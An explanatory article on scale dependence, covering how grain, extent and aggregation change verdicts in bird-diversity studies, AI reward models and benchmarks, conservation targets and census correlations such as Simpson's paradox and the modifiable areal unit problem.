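# Scale dependence when specifying and evaluating AI objectives

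## What scale is and how it can change a verdict

Scale dependence is the tendency of a measurement, or a judgement based on measurements, to change with the size of the units measured. Scale can refer to space (a garden or a continent), time (an afternoon or a century) or level of organisation (a cell, an animal or a herd). The same facts can support opposite conclusions at different scales. For example, bird diversity can rise at local sites while falling globally, and census data from the same households can yield different correlations under different zone boundaries. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face this problem because they must turn a loose aim, such as helpfulness, into numbers, and each number covers a particular set of people, tasks and days.

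In AI, "scaling" usually means building larger models with more data and computing power, which is a separate subject. The scale at which developers judge a model does not depend on the model's size. They can judge a very large model on single replies, or a tiny one by its effects on a whole city over ten years.

### Grain, extent and level

Levin (1992), in *The problem of pattern and scale in ecology*, called pattern and scale the central problem of ecology and argued that no single scale is the natural one for studying an ecological system. Such systems vary over a range of distances, periods and levels of organisation, and observers filter what they see by choosing where on that range to look. Levin counted living things among the observers. A seed that lies dormant through a dry year escapes a fluctuation that a growing plant has to endure, so dormancy changes how much variability the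 species experiences. Levin added that the mechanism behind a pattern typically operates at a different scale from the pattern itself. Some patterns emerge from the combined behaviour of many small units, and others come from constraints at a larger scale.

Brian and Catford (2023), in *Ecological scale and context dependence*, describe scale as a property of how people observe a system, not of the system itself. A plant stays the same whether a botanist studies it alone or maps its species across a continent. But the two scales are not equally good, because the botanist's question determines which study is useful.

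The scale of a study can be specified by its extent, which is the whole area, period or population it covers, and its grain, which is the size of the smallest unit it records. Wiens (1989), in *Spatial scaling in ecology*, compared them to the overall size of a sieve and the size of its mesh. An ecologist who looks for a foreign weed in a field of 100 metres by 100, using plots of one square metre, has an extent of 10,000 square metres and a grain of one square metre. Similarly, a fortnight of daily temperature readings has an extent of two weeks and a grain of one day. Researchers cannot detect patterns finer than the grain, and they can generalise beyond the extent only by assuming that the same processes hold there, an assumption Wiens regarded as plainly false. Because of cost, researchers who want to cover more ground tend to use bigger plots and lose detail.

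A level of organisation is a tier at which parts make up a whole, such as leaf, plant and population. Brian and Catford report a comparison of more than 160 pairs of native and introduced plant species. At the level of the leaf, the introduced species tended to lose more water through their pores, but sap flow through whole plants was roughly equal. Whether introduced plants use more water therefore depends on the level measured, and a botanist who multiplied the leaf result up to the whole plant would get it wrong.

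The last term is aggregation, which means combining many measurements into one figure by a stated rule, such as a sum, a mean, a minimum or a vote. The rule can determine whether a larger grain raises or lowers the result. In an example from Wiens, larger plots lower measured diversity if surveyors record a species only when it covers some minimum share of a plot, because they miss more of the rare species, but raise it if surveyors record every species present, because they find more of them.

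A change of scale often alters only the size of an effect, but sometimes it causes a reversal, changing the effect's sign or which of two options comes out better. In the hardwood forests of the north-eastern United States, the least flycatcher tends to keep another small bird, the American redstart, off four-hectare plots, yet across the whole region the two species tend to occur together. Wiens attributes this to their choice of similar habitat, which outweighs their local competition over a large enough area. Such reversals are a minority. In *Embracing scale-dependence to achieve a deeper understanding of biodiversity* (2018), Chase, McGill and colleagues analysed many earlier studies and found that the measured effects on biodiversity nearly always grew or shrank with scale, while nearly 10% changed direction.

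### How an AI objective becomes a number

An objective is the aim that developers set for an AI system, either in words or through the signal that trains it. For chatbots, the classic way to turn a stated aim into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, developers optimise the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

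The usual reward model gives each response a score. If the preferred response scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, averaged over all the comparisons.

This procedure already includes several choices about scale. The unit is one response to one prompt. The weighting follows the mix of the data, so a topic that supplies a tenth of the training prompts has about a tenth of the weight in the average that the procedure tries to raise. The extent is limited to the prompts and people the developers happened to include, so people who are affected by a response but took no part in the comparisons have no influence on the score.

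The horizon, meaning how far into the future consequences count, is the least visible of these choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Lambert notes that training from human feedback usually sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. But an episode is normally a single response, so there are no later steps to count. Effects on the user a week later influence the score only to the extent that the person comparing the responses guessed at them. Developers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, though this is not the standard set-up.

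Computing a reward can also involve aggregation. Some reward models score every step of a chain of reasoning, and Lambert lists several ways to combine the step scores, including the mean and the minimum. Suppose one solution gets 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for its four steps and another gets 0.7 for each. From the same step scores, the first solution ranks higher by the mean (0.725 to 0.7) and the second ranks higher by the minimum (0.7 to 0.2).

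Human feedback is now only one stage of training. Leading developers also use rewards that a program assigns, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These rewards don't depend on an annotator's taste, but someone still decides which problems to include, how many of each kind, and whether to reward only the final answer.

The most common evaluation gives a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and reports the percentage it gets right. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, points out that this percentage can be read as a measure of how well the model does on those particular questions or as an estimate of how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second reading has a larger extent. On a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly under the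 first reading but not under the second, so whether one model "beat" another depended on which population the evaluator had in mind.

The choice of unit is also debatable. Questions that come in groups, such as several about the same passage, are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed on two popular tests that treating the group as the unit can make the margin of error more than three times as large. A lead that looks secure when each question is counted separately may then fall within the margin of error.

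The mix of items usually determines the weighting, without anyone having decided what it should be. LMArena (now Arena) is a website with an influential ranking of models, based on visitors' votes between two responses shown side by side. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models. They found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and related subjects, and that models' ranks changed with the kind of prompt. More than a thousand prompts were bare greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. The overall ranking fairly measures which model these visitors prefer on the prompts they type, but a hospital choosing a model has a different question to answer.

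The mix matters more on some tests than on others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed items from overrepresented subjects. Overall scores changed substantially where models performed unevenly across subjects, but hardly changed where they performed evenly. This is expected, since the weights make no difference when every subject has the same average.

### A worked reversal

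The mix of tasks can cause worse problems than a shifted score. Suppose a company logs 100 attempted tasks for each of two assistants, A and B.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 |
| Assistant B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 |

A is better than B on both easy and hard tasks, yet B leads overall by 76 to 58. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903.

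An overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of attempts. A spent most of its attempts on hard tasks, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. B spent most of its attempts on easy tasks, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. Depending on the mix of tasks, A's overall rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90% and B's anywhere from 40% to 85%. Because these ranges overlap, some pairs of mixes put B ahead. If A's rate on hard tasks had been higher than B's rate on easy tasks, B could not have come out ahead with any mix.

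The reversal disappears if both assistants face the same share w of easy tasks. A then solves 50 + 40w per cent of all tasks and B solves 40 + 45w per cent, so A leads by 10 − 5w percentage points, which is at least 5.

Whether the company should use the total or the breakdown depends on what it wants to know. If it wants to know how many of the logged tasks got done, the totals of 76 for B and 58 for A are enough. If it wants to choose an assistant for next year's work, and a manager had been sending the hard tasks to A, then it should compare the two on the same mix of tasks and choose A. Difficulty here is a confounder, something that affects both which assistant gets a task and whether the task gets solved.

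The same table could arise if the tasks arrived at random and B began each one by helping the user split the request into simpler parts, after which the log recorded it as easy. Much of B's skill would then consist in turning hard tasks into easy ones. Comparing the assistants within each level of difficulty would ignore that skill, so the total would be the better guide. Difficulty would be a mediator, a step through which the choice of assistant affects the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birth control pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. A doctor who wants to know the net effect of the pill should not hold pregnancy fixed. No statistical test can tell a confounder from a mediator on data like these, so the company has to know how the tasks got their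 labels.

Writers on AI sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separating the test items by context revealed significant losses in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but in the strict sense the direction has to differ from the total in every group, and here the harm appeared only in some contexts. If the same items are used before and after training, each group has the same weight in both totals, so a strict reversal cannot happen. Averaging can still hide a real harm without reversing anything, and that is probably the more common danger.

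### Three causes of reversal

The assistants example shows a reversal by weighting, in which groups make up different shares of the two totals. The same thing happened in early Covid-19 figures. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients died more often. To interpret a reversal like this, an analyst needs the counts for each group and some knowledge of how people or tasks ended up in those groups. In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of a reversal in a randomly drawn table was at most about 3%. That is only mildly reassuring, because managers do not assign tasks at random and an analyst can divide the same data in many ways.

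Reversal by interaction happens when the value of one unit's action depends on what other units do, and has nothing to do with shares. One spectator who stands up at a football match gets a better view, but when the whole crowd stands, hardly anyone sees better than before and everyone's legs ache. Dividing the crowd by age, height or ticket price would not explain this result, because it depends on how many people stand. Units can also overlap, as when ten guests all bring the same dish, the one any host would most like to receive. Testing a thousand spectators one at a time would show that each benefits from standing alone, but not what happens when they all stand. It would help to compare whole crowds in which few people stand with others in which many do.

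A reversal by delay occurs when early and late effects have opposite signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, for another purpose, of a strong Belgian beer that makes for a cheerful afternoon and a headache the next morning. A study that ends at midnight will record the cheerfulness and miss the headache. Adding more drinkers or dividing them into finer groups will not correct this. The researcher has to keep recording until the late effect has had time to appear, and has to follow some people who did not drink. Wiens complained of a similar mistake in land management, where officials apply policies to large areas based on very short studies. Wiens likened it to taking two snapshots of a forest a few moments apart and using one to predict the other. The prediction would be accurate but would reveal nothing about how forests change. Even a complete record does not settle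 how much a headache tomorrow should count against pleasure today. A discount factor sets that weight, whether or not the person who chose the number considered the question.

Real cases can mix these causes. Flycatchers keep redstarts off a plot through interaction, but good forest also draws both species to the same parts of the region. Habitat therefore plays roughly the same role as difficulty in the log of tasks, because it affects both figures and makes the regional result differ from the local one. To separate the effects of interaction and habitat, an ecologist would want plots in good and poor forest, with and without flycatchers.

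## Bird diversity that rises locally and falls globally

Since 1966, observers for the North American Breeding Bird Survey have followed fixed routes of about 40 kilometres, stopping 50 times on each to record every bird they see or hear in three minutes. Jarzyna and Jetz (2018), in *Taxonomic and functional diversity change is scale dependent*, used nearly 50 years of these counts to measure how bird diversity had changed. On average, it rose at every scale they examined except the global one, where it fell.

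### From 50 kilometres to the globe

Jarzyna and Jetz kept 447 routes with surveys from both 1969 and 2013, and 494 species. They left out nocturnal and ocean birds, which such counts tend to miss. Because observers overlook some birds, the researchers treated the five segments of each route as five attempts to find each species, and used these to estimate how often it went undetected. They repeated the analysis with the United States divided into square cells 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 kilometres wide, then with the continental United States as a whole, and finally with the globe.

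About 90% of the 50-kilometre cells gained species. Average growth stayed fairly constant as cell size increased. At the largest scales within the country, however, the number of species gained rose while the percentage growth fell. Despite these average gains, some regions lost diversity, including the south-eastern United States, where it declined at local, intermediate and regional scales.

Jarzyna and Jetz used a different kind of data for the globe. They counted 21 bird species that had gone extinct, or probably had, since 1969, and assumed that all others were still present. The loss is about 0.2% of the world's roughly 10,000 bird species. A global count of this kind can only fall, because no species can arrive from outside and new ones take far longer than 50 years to evolve. The count also includes birds that never lived in North America. The reversal therefore depends on a change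 of extent as well as grain, and the study does not establish what happened to local diversity on other continents.

The researchers also measured functional diversity, the variety of ways birds live and feed. They arranged the species in a tree according to body mass, diet and feeding place, and added up the lengths of the branches for the birds present. Adding a hawk to a group of finches adds a longer branch than adding another seed-eating finch. Functional diversity also rose at every scale except the global one, though at large scales it changed less than the number of species did. Jarzyna and Jetz took this smaller change as a sign of resilience, since a large area has many species that do similar things and could stand in for one another. But they were worried that insect-eaters and ground-feeders made up a shrinking share of the species at every scale, because these birds help to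 control pests. A shrinking share doesn't prove that an area lost insect-eating species, since other groups may have gained more.

All these measures depend on whether a species is present, so ten sparrows count as much as ten thousand. Counts of individual birds look much worse. American Bird Conservancy's *Study Shows How Millions of Bird Sightings Unlock Precision Conservation* cites a 2019 estimate that the United States and Canada had lost nearly 3 billion birds since 1970. According to *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant* (2025), 75% of the species studied were declining, most steeply where they were most common. A species that declines where it is most common while spreading at the edges of its range can raise the diversity of many cells even as its total population shrinks.

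### Three islands

Ecologists distinguish the number of species at one site (local diversity), the number across all sites (regional diversity) and how much the sites differ in their species (between-site diversity). Blowes, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization*, calculate between-site diversity by dividing regional diversity by average local diversity. The ratio is 1 if every site has the same species, and it equals the number of sites if no two sites share a species.

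Suppose three islands each have 10 species found nowhere else. Each island then loses 2 of them and gains 4 new species, the same 4 on every island.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Species on one island | 10 | 12 |
| Species on any two islands together | 20 | 20 |
| Species on all three islands together | 30 | 28 |
| Regional diversity divided by local diversity | 3.0 | 2.33 |

A survey of one island will show a gain in species, a survey of two will show no change, and a survey of all three will show a loss. Each of the six lost species lived on only one island, so it disappears from the whole region. The newcomers raise the count on every island but add only four species to the region.

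More generally, if each of n islands loses L species found only there and gains the same G newcomers, local diversity changes by G − L and regional diversity by G − nL. Local diversity rises while regional diversity falls whenever G is more than L but less than nL. If each island loses two species, this happens with 3 to 5 newcomers on three islands and with 3 to 199 on a hundred. The more islands the region includes, the wider the range of G that produces the reversal.

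If each island had instead gained four newcomers found on no other island, local diversity would still be 12, but regional diversity would be 36 and the ratio would still be 3.0. An ecologist who knows only the local average can't tell these cases apart, even by weighting some islands more than others. The reversal comes from overlap between the islands, so the ecologist needs to know which species live where. The same arithmetic applies to other things that spread, such as popular research topics among scientists.

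The newcomers must already have lived elsewhere, so they add nothing to the number of species in the world, which has fallen by six. In this example diversity already falls at the regional scale. But among North American birds, arrivals outpaced disappearances even across the continental United States as a whole, and diversity fell only globally. Jarzyna and Jetz suggest that new habitats, restoration projects, introduced species and ranges shifting with the climate explain the increase, though they did not test these explanations separately.

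### How often sites converge

The island pattern is one of six that Blowes and colleagues describe, since local and regional diversity can each rise or fall, and by different amounts. They compiled 461 sets of sites surveyed over periods of 10 to 91 years, plus 64 comparisons of species lists, some spanning more than 500 years. The most common outcome was no change in how much the sites differed. On average, local diversity grew by about 0.4% a year and regional diversity by about 0.06%, so sites became more alike by about 0.3% a year. Both averages were positive, so in these data scale typically changed the size of the trend but not its sign.

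Even the convergence depended on which data Blowes and colleagues included. It was strongest in the old species lists, which tend to cover large areas and long periods. When they left out every dataset with only two points in time, the average shifted slightly towards sites becoming more different, though the margin of error included zero. Most of their data came from well-studied parts of the world, so the balance in the tropics could be quite different.

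*Meta-analysis of multidecadal biodiversity trends in Europe* (Pilotto, Kühn and colleagues, 2020) covers 161 local records, each spanning 15 to 91 years, with about 6,200 kinds of organism in total. The number of species rose overall and the mix of species changed faster, while the number of individuals showed no clear trend. Trends differed greatly between groups. For example, birds and aquatic invertebrates became more diverse, while land invertebrates became less abundant.

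Recent studies that compare damaged places with undamaged ones find clearer local losses. *The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2,133 publications that compared sites under human pressure, such as polluted or farmed land, with reference sites. In the 1,139 comparisons that included local diversity, the affected sites had about 17% fewer species on average. Human pressure tended to make sites more alike across large areas and more different across small ones, with no general trend toward similarity. The direction of this effect therefore also depends on scale.

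Bird communities in Colombia become more alike across large distances where pasture replaces forest. Socolar, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical biodiversity loss from land-use change is severely underestimated by local-scale assessments*, counted birds at 848 points in natural habitat, mostly forest, and in cattle pasture across 13 regions. Other things being equal, pastures hundreds of kilometres apart have much the same birds, while distant forests have very different ones. As a result, the loss from turning forest into pasture was on average 60% worse across the country than within a single region. Estimates came within 5% of the national figure only when the researchers pooled six or seven regions, whereas most field studies cover one. The 60% figure depends partly on modelled ranges for 643 species that nobody detected during the fieldwork, but the contrast between forest and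 pasture also appears in the raw counts.

*Five Decades of Citizen Science Reveal Erosion of Hotspots*, a study of changes in plant diversity, found that places with many plant species tended to lose some, while places with few tended to gain some. Chance could produce part of this pattern, because a site with an unusually high first count will probably have a lower one next time. But chance would not explain why the spreading plants were often widespread weeds and the declining ones were often specialists with small ranges. We would expect that difference from the island example.

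Scale also affects which causes ecologists find. Biologists have long debated whether places where plants grow faster, and so produce more food, support more species. *Revisiting spatial scale in the productivity–species richness relationship* (McBride, Cusens and Gillman, 2014) compared plant growth with the number of plant species in natural regions around the world. Growth accounted for 19% of the variation in species number among regions of 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, 61% among those of 100,000 to a million, and 72% among the largest. Some of that increase came from comparing very different kinds of vegetation, but the relationship also grew stronger with size within moist tropical forests alone, where the figures were 0%, 21% and 58%.

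The relationship between plant growth and the number of bird species also varies by location. Tavernia (2025), in *Quantifying the scale dependence of primary productivity-species-richness relationships*, used the same North American bird survey and allowed the relationship to vary continuously across the map. It typically changed over distances of 1,000 to 2,200 kilometres, depending on the measure of plant growth. More growth went with more bird species mainly in areas with little growth, and elsewhere there was often no detectable relationship, a difference that a single figure for the whole country would not show.

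### The dispute over local losses

Ecologists agree that species are going extinct globally at an unusually high rate, but they disagree about what is happening at the average site. A 2013 synthesis of plant surveys, led by Mark Vellend, found no overall change in the number of species at local sites. A 2014 synthesis of mostly marine data, led by Maria Dornelas, found the same. In both, gains at some sites roughly offset losses at others.

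Gonzalez, Cardinale and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating local biodiversity change*, objected that the monitored sites did not represent the world. Most were in Europe and the United States or in nearby seas. Some temperate and Mediterranean habitats had up to five times their proportionate share of the plant sites, while some tropical habitats had less than a tenth of theirs. The plant synthesis also excluded land that people had converted to fields or towns. One of its sites was Dalby Söderskog, a forest fragment of 0.36 square kilometres in Sweden that had lost about three species in 69 years. Farms and towns had replaced nearly all the forest around it, but the synthesis did not count the losses on that land.

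Gonzalez and colleagues also criticised the baselines. If a survey begins just after a fire or a volcanic eruption, the returning species look like a net gain, although the site may still have fewer species than it had before. The plant synthesis included the recovery of Mount St Helens. When they removed the studies of recovery, the remaining sites had lost between 1% and 11% of their species. They also found larger losses in longer studies, averaging 4% after 10 years and 17% after 50 in the plant data. Some species survive for decades after the damage that eventually kills them off, so a short study could miss a reversal caused by this delay.

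Vellend, Dornelas and colleagues, in *Estimates of local biodiversity change over time stand up to scrutiny* (2017), accepted that the sites were geographically biased, as both original papers had acknowledged. But they pointed out that this bias doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The few plant studies from South America, Asia, Australia and Africa showed gains on average, but only two were from Africa and five from Australia, so they offer little reassurance about the bias. They also agreed that turning natural land into cropland or car parks reduces local diversity, so their claim of no net change applies only to land that hasn't been converted in this way.

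Vellend and colleagues had a stronger reply about the length of the studies. In the mainly marine data, the link between longer studies and larger losses depended on a single count of 43 species in 1911, at a site where later counts were all below 20. In the plant data, the line fitted by Gonzalez and colleagues implied that a study lasting zero years would find a gain. When Vellend and colleagues forced the line through zero, the decline disappeared. This test is not decisive by itself, because a straight line through zero fits badly if losses come late. But they had also expanded the plant data from 155 studies to 212, and they found no significant link in the larger set, with or without forcing the line through zero.

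Vellend and colleagues argued that a world with fires and logging also has places recovering from them, and that leaving those places out creates its own bias. Removing the recovery studies from the larger dataset gave a range from a 5% loss to a 3% gain. This part of the dispute is largely about whether to ask how a site has changed since monitoring began or how many species it has lost because of people. The second question requires an undisturbed place for comparison, because a survey that starts in 1970 can't show earlier losses. Murphy and Romanuk (2013), in *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances*, made 327 such comparisons and found 18.3% fewer species in disturbed places. Their rules favoured losses to some extent, since they counted only native species in studies of invasive species. Their figure, like the 17% of Keck and colleagues, applies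 to places that people have disturbed, so it could be correct even if the average monitored site has not changed.

Jarzyna and Jetz noted that the two original syntheses pooled sites whose areas differed by a factor of up to 100 million, so "local" had no consistent meaning. An average of zero is also a poor guide to any particular place. Gonzalez and colleagues stressed that an ecosystem depends on the species that live in it, not on a worldwide mean, and Vellend and colleagues agreed that the mean has only indirect practical importance.

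Newer data show no single trend. *Six Decades of Losses and Gains in Alpha Diversity* (2025) estimated that European forest plots had on average 6% fewer plant species in 2020 than in 1960, while diversity rose overall in alpine and far northern regions. The trends depended heavily on which years the researchers compared. It seems safe to say that local losses are common and often severe where people convert or pollute land. It is still unclear, especially in the tropics, whether the average site elsewhere is losing species.

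### What a conservation target would reward

Jarzyna and Jetz observe that international biodiversity targets depend on scale but do not address it explicitly. Suppose an agency pays the wardens of the three islands according to the average number of species per island. The easiest way to earn the money is to release the same four hardy species on every island. The wardens would be paid for raising the average from 10 to 12 even as six unique species died out.

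A target for the regional total would give the wardens a reason to save those six. But it would give the same credit for a species with one small colony as for one that thrives on every island, so the wardens could let most of the land decline as long as each species survived somewhere. A target of no global extinctions would constrain local conditions even less. Farmland could lose all its insect-eating birds, and farmers could lose their pest control, as long as the same species survived on another continent.

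The agency might instead reward between-site diversity, since convergence caused the problem. If the wardens then removed the four newcomers, each island would have 8 species and the region 24, and the ratio would return to 3.0. The agency would meet its target with a fifth fewer species than at the start, both locally and regionally. Removing the newcomers may be good policy if they are harmful invaders, but wiping out a native species that all three islands shared would raise the ratio just as much.

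A scale-explicit target would at least specify what the agency is measuring. Leroy (2023) recommends stating the grain, the extent and the lag, meaning the time between the surveys being compared. *Bridging macroecology and temporal dynamics to better attribute global change impacts* (Gaüzère, Violle and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking a species accumulation curve, which gives the number of species found at one site, at two sites together, and so on up to the whole region. For the islands, the curve changes from 10, 20 and 30 species to 12, 20 and 28. An agency could require that no point on the curve falls, allowing for sampling error, and the wardens would then fail at the third point. The Colombian results suggest that a curve covering only one or two regions would miss much of the damage.

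The agency would also need to decide what change to expect without human interference, since species come and go naturally. *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change* (2025) set this baseline with a model of natural arrivals and extinctions, then compared local, between-site and regional trends with the model's predictions.

Even a complete curve shows only the number of species, not which ones are present. *Little long-term change in regional species richness of tropical butterflies* (2025) found no systematic decline in the number of species over 166 years, but butterflies that live in many countries or tolerate open land had increased, while those unique to the area or dependent on forest were stable or declining. An agency that cares which species are present has to name the ones it wants to protect, and it has to count individuals to detect the loss of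 3 billion birds.

The agency also has to decide what to do when the scales conflict. A project might bring more birds to a hundred towns and cause one species to go extinct. A rule that no point on the curve may fall would forbid this project, because the extinction would lower the last point, which covers the whole world. If the agency finds that rule too strict, it will have to say how many local gains would make up for an extinction, if any number would.

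## Census results that depend on where the boundaries are drawn

Widening a bird survey adds new land and new species. Census data allow a cleaner comparison because an analyst can keep the same people and change only how they are grouped.

### Foreign birth and illiteracy in 1930

In 1930, foreign-born residents of the United States were more likely to be illiterate than native-born residents, yet states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used this contrast to warn sociologists that a correlation between areas can't substitute for a correlation between people. Researchers had made that substitution without saying so in well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates, because they had no data on individuals.

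A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Robinson's census table covers about 97 million people aged ten or over. Of the 13.217 million who were foreign-born, 1.304 million (9.9%) were illiterate, compared with 2.614 million (3.1%) of the 84.055 million who were native-born. Recalculating the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate from these counts gives 0.118 for individuals, as Robinson reported. With each state as one data point, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. With the nine larger census divisions as the data points, it was −0.619.

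The likely explanation is that most immigrants lived in the North and West, where schooling was better, and few lived in the South, where illiteracy was highest. Region therefore plays much the same role here as task difficulty does in Simpson's paradox.

Both correlations are correct. The individual figures would help an official choose whom to invite to reading classes, and the state figures would help the official decide where to send teachers, which would often be places with few immigrants.

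The reversal follows from some short algebra. The covariance of two traits is the average, over all people, of the product of two deviations, one for each trait, from the national average. (Dividing it by the spread of each trait gives the correlation.) A person's deviation from the national average is the person's deviation from the state average plus the state's deviation from the national one. Multiplying these sums for the two traits gives four products. The two mixed products disappear, because deviations from a state's own average add up to zero within that state. That leaves

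total covariance = Σ pₛ (x̄ₛ − x̄)(ȳₛ − ȳ) + Σ pₛ Covₛ(x, y),

where pₛ is the share of the population in state s, x̄ₛ and ȳₛ are the state's averages, and Covₛ is the covariance among its residents. The first sum is the between-state part and the second is the within-state part. They can have opposite signs, as in this invented country of two states with 1,000 people each.

| | North | South | Both |
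|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate among the foreign-born | 30 of 300 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 400 |
| Illiterate among the native-born | 10 of 700 | 80 of 900 | 90 of 1,600 |
| Share foreign-born | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Share illiterate | 4% | 10% | 7% |

For yes-or-no traits, the covariance is the share of people with both traits minus the product of the two separate shares. This is 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.018 in the North and 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 in the South, so the within-state part is their average, 0.014. The between-state part is 0.1 × (−0.03) = −0.003. The total is positive, at 0.011, but someone with only the two bottom rows of the table can calculate only the between-state part, −0.003.

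Converting covariances to correlations then magnifies the between-state part, which is what the map shows. State averages vary much less than individuals do, so dividing by their small spread produces a large correlation. In this example, the correlation between states is exactly −1 because two points always lie on a line, but the between-state part contributes only −0.03 to the individual correlation of 0.11. In Robinson's other example, the correlation is also magnified but keeps its sign. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for census divisions.

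Robinson also argued that the two kinds of correlation will practically never be equal, because traits are never more strongly correlated within fairly uniform groups than in the whole population. The figures on foreign birth contradict that premise. The part between divisions is negative, so the part within them must exceed the total, and the typical correlation inside a division must be above 0.118. Robinson's warning still holds without the premise, because a state's totals for two traits do not determine how many residents have both.

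Later writers named the mistake the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" means group-level. Group totals do set some limits on what individuals can have done. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, gives the example of a district with 100 white and 300 Hispanic voters where a candidate gets 10% of the vote. That is 40 votes, so the candidate's support was at most 40% among white voters and about 13% among Hispanic voters. If the candidate had won half the vote, however, white support could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. Narrowing such a range takes an assumption about how voters behave across districts, and statisticians have not agreed on one. The political scientist Gary King published *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* in 1997, and more than twenty sets of authors have proposed methods since then, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological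 Inference* (2026).

### Zone size and zone boundaries

Robinson took the state boundaries as given, but officials can redraw most boundaries. Statistical results can change with the size and boundaries of the zones into which analysts group their data, which is called the modifiable areal unit problem. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) divides it into two effects. The scale effect comes from merging small zones or splitting large ones. The zoning effect comes from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of zones about the same.

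Wong illustrates both with Washington, D.C. The 2000 census divided the city into 433 block groups, which nest inside 188 tracts. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across block groups and 0.32 across tracts, so the scale effect was small. The average share of non-white residents was about 72% across both block groups and tracts but 56% across the city's 27 zip codes, while the true share for the city was 69%. These averages differ from the true share because they count every zone equally, and weighting each zone by its population would remove the discrepancy. Another invented example, a city with four equally populated quarters, shows that weighting does not correct a correlation in the same way.

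| Quarter | Residents over 65 | Residents without a car |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 14% | 10% |
| North-east | 10% | 14% |
| South-west | 10% | 6% |
| South-east | 6% | 10% |

Across the four quarters, the correlation between the share of residents over 65 and the share without a car is zero. If the city merges the quarters into a northern and a southern half, the north has 12% over 65 and 12% without a car, and the south has 8% of each, so the older half has fewer cars. If it merges them into a western and an eastern half, the west has 12% over 65 and 8% without a car, and the east has 8% over 65 and 12% without a car, so the older half has more cars. Both maps have two zones of equal size and the same residents, so the reversal is purely a zoning effect.

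Merging zones averages out the differences inside each new zone and keeps the differences between zones. In the algebra above, redrawing the map moves covariance from one sum to the other without changing the total. This does not depend on interaction or delay.

The geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, who named the modifiable areal unit problem in 1979, demonstrated it with the 99 counties of Iowa. Across counties, the correlation between the Republican share of the vote and the share of older residents was 0.3466. When they combined the counties into larger regions in different ways, they got correlations from 0.265 to 0.862, according to Cai and Hao's *Guiding Geospatial Analysis Processes in Dealing with Modifiable Areal Unit Problems*. An analyst could have called the link weak or very strong, depending on the regions.

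Openshaw and Taylor also generated thousands of random groupings. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, repeated this on artificial data with the same county map and starting correlation, and a similar tendency for neighbouring counties to be alike. These are the results of 1,000 random groupings at each size, for a pair of variables chosen as one of the more extreme.

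| Number of zones | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (no grouping) | 0.35 | – | – |
| 45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

With 45 zones, every random map gave a positive correlation. With ten zones, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.26 and roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that about one map in five would give a negative correlation.

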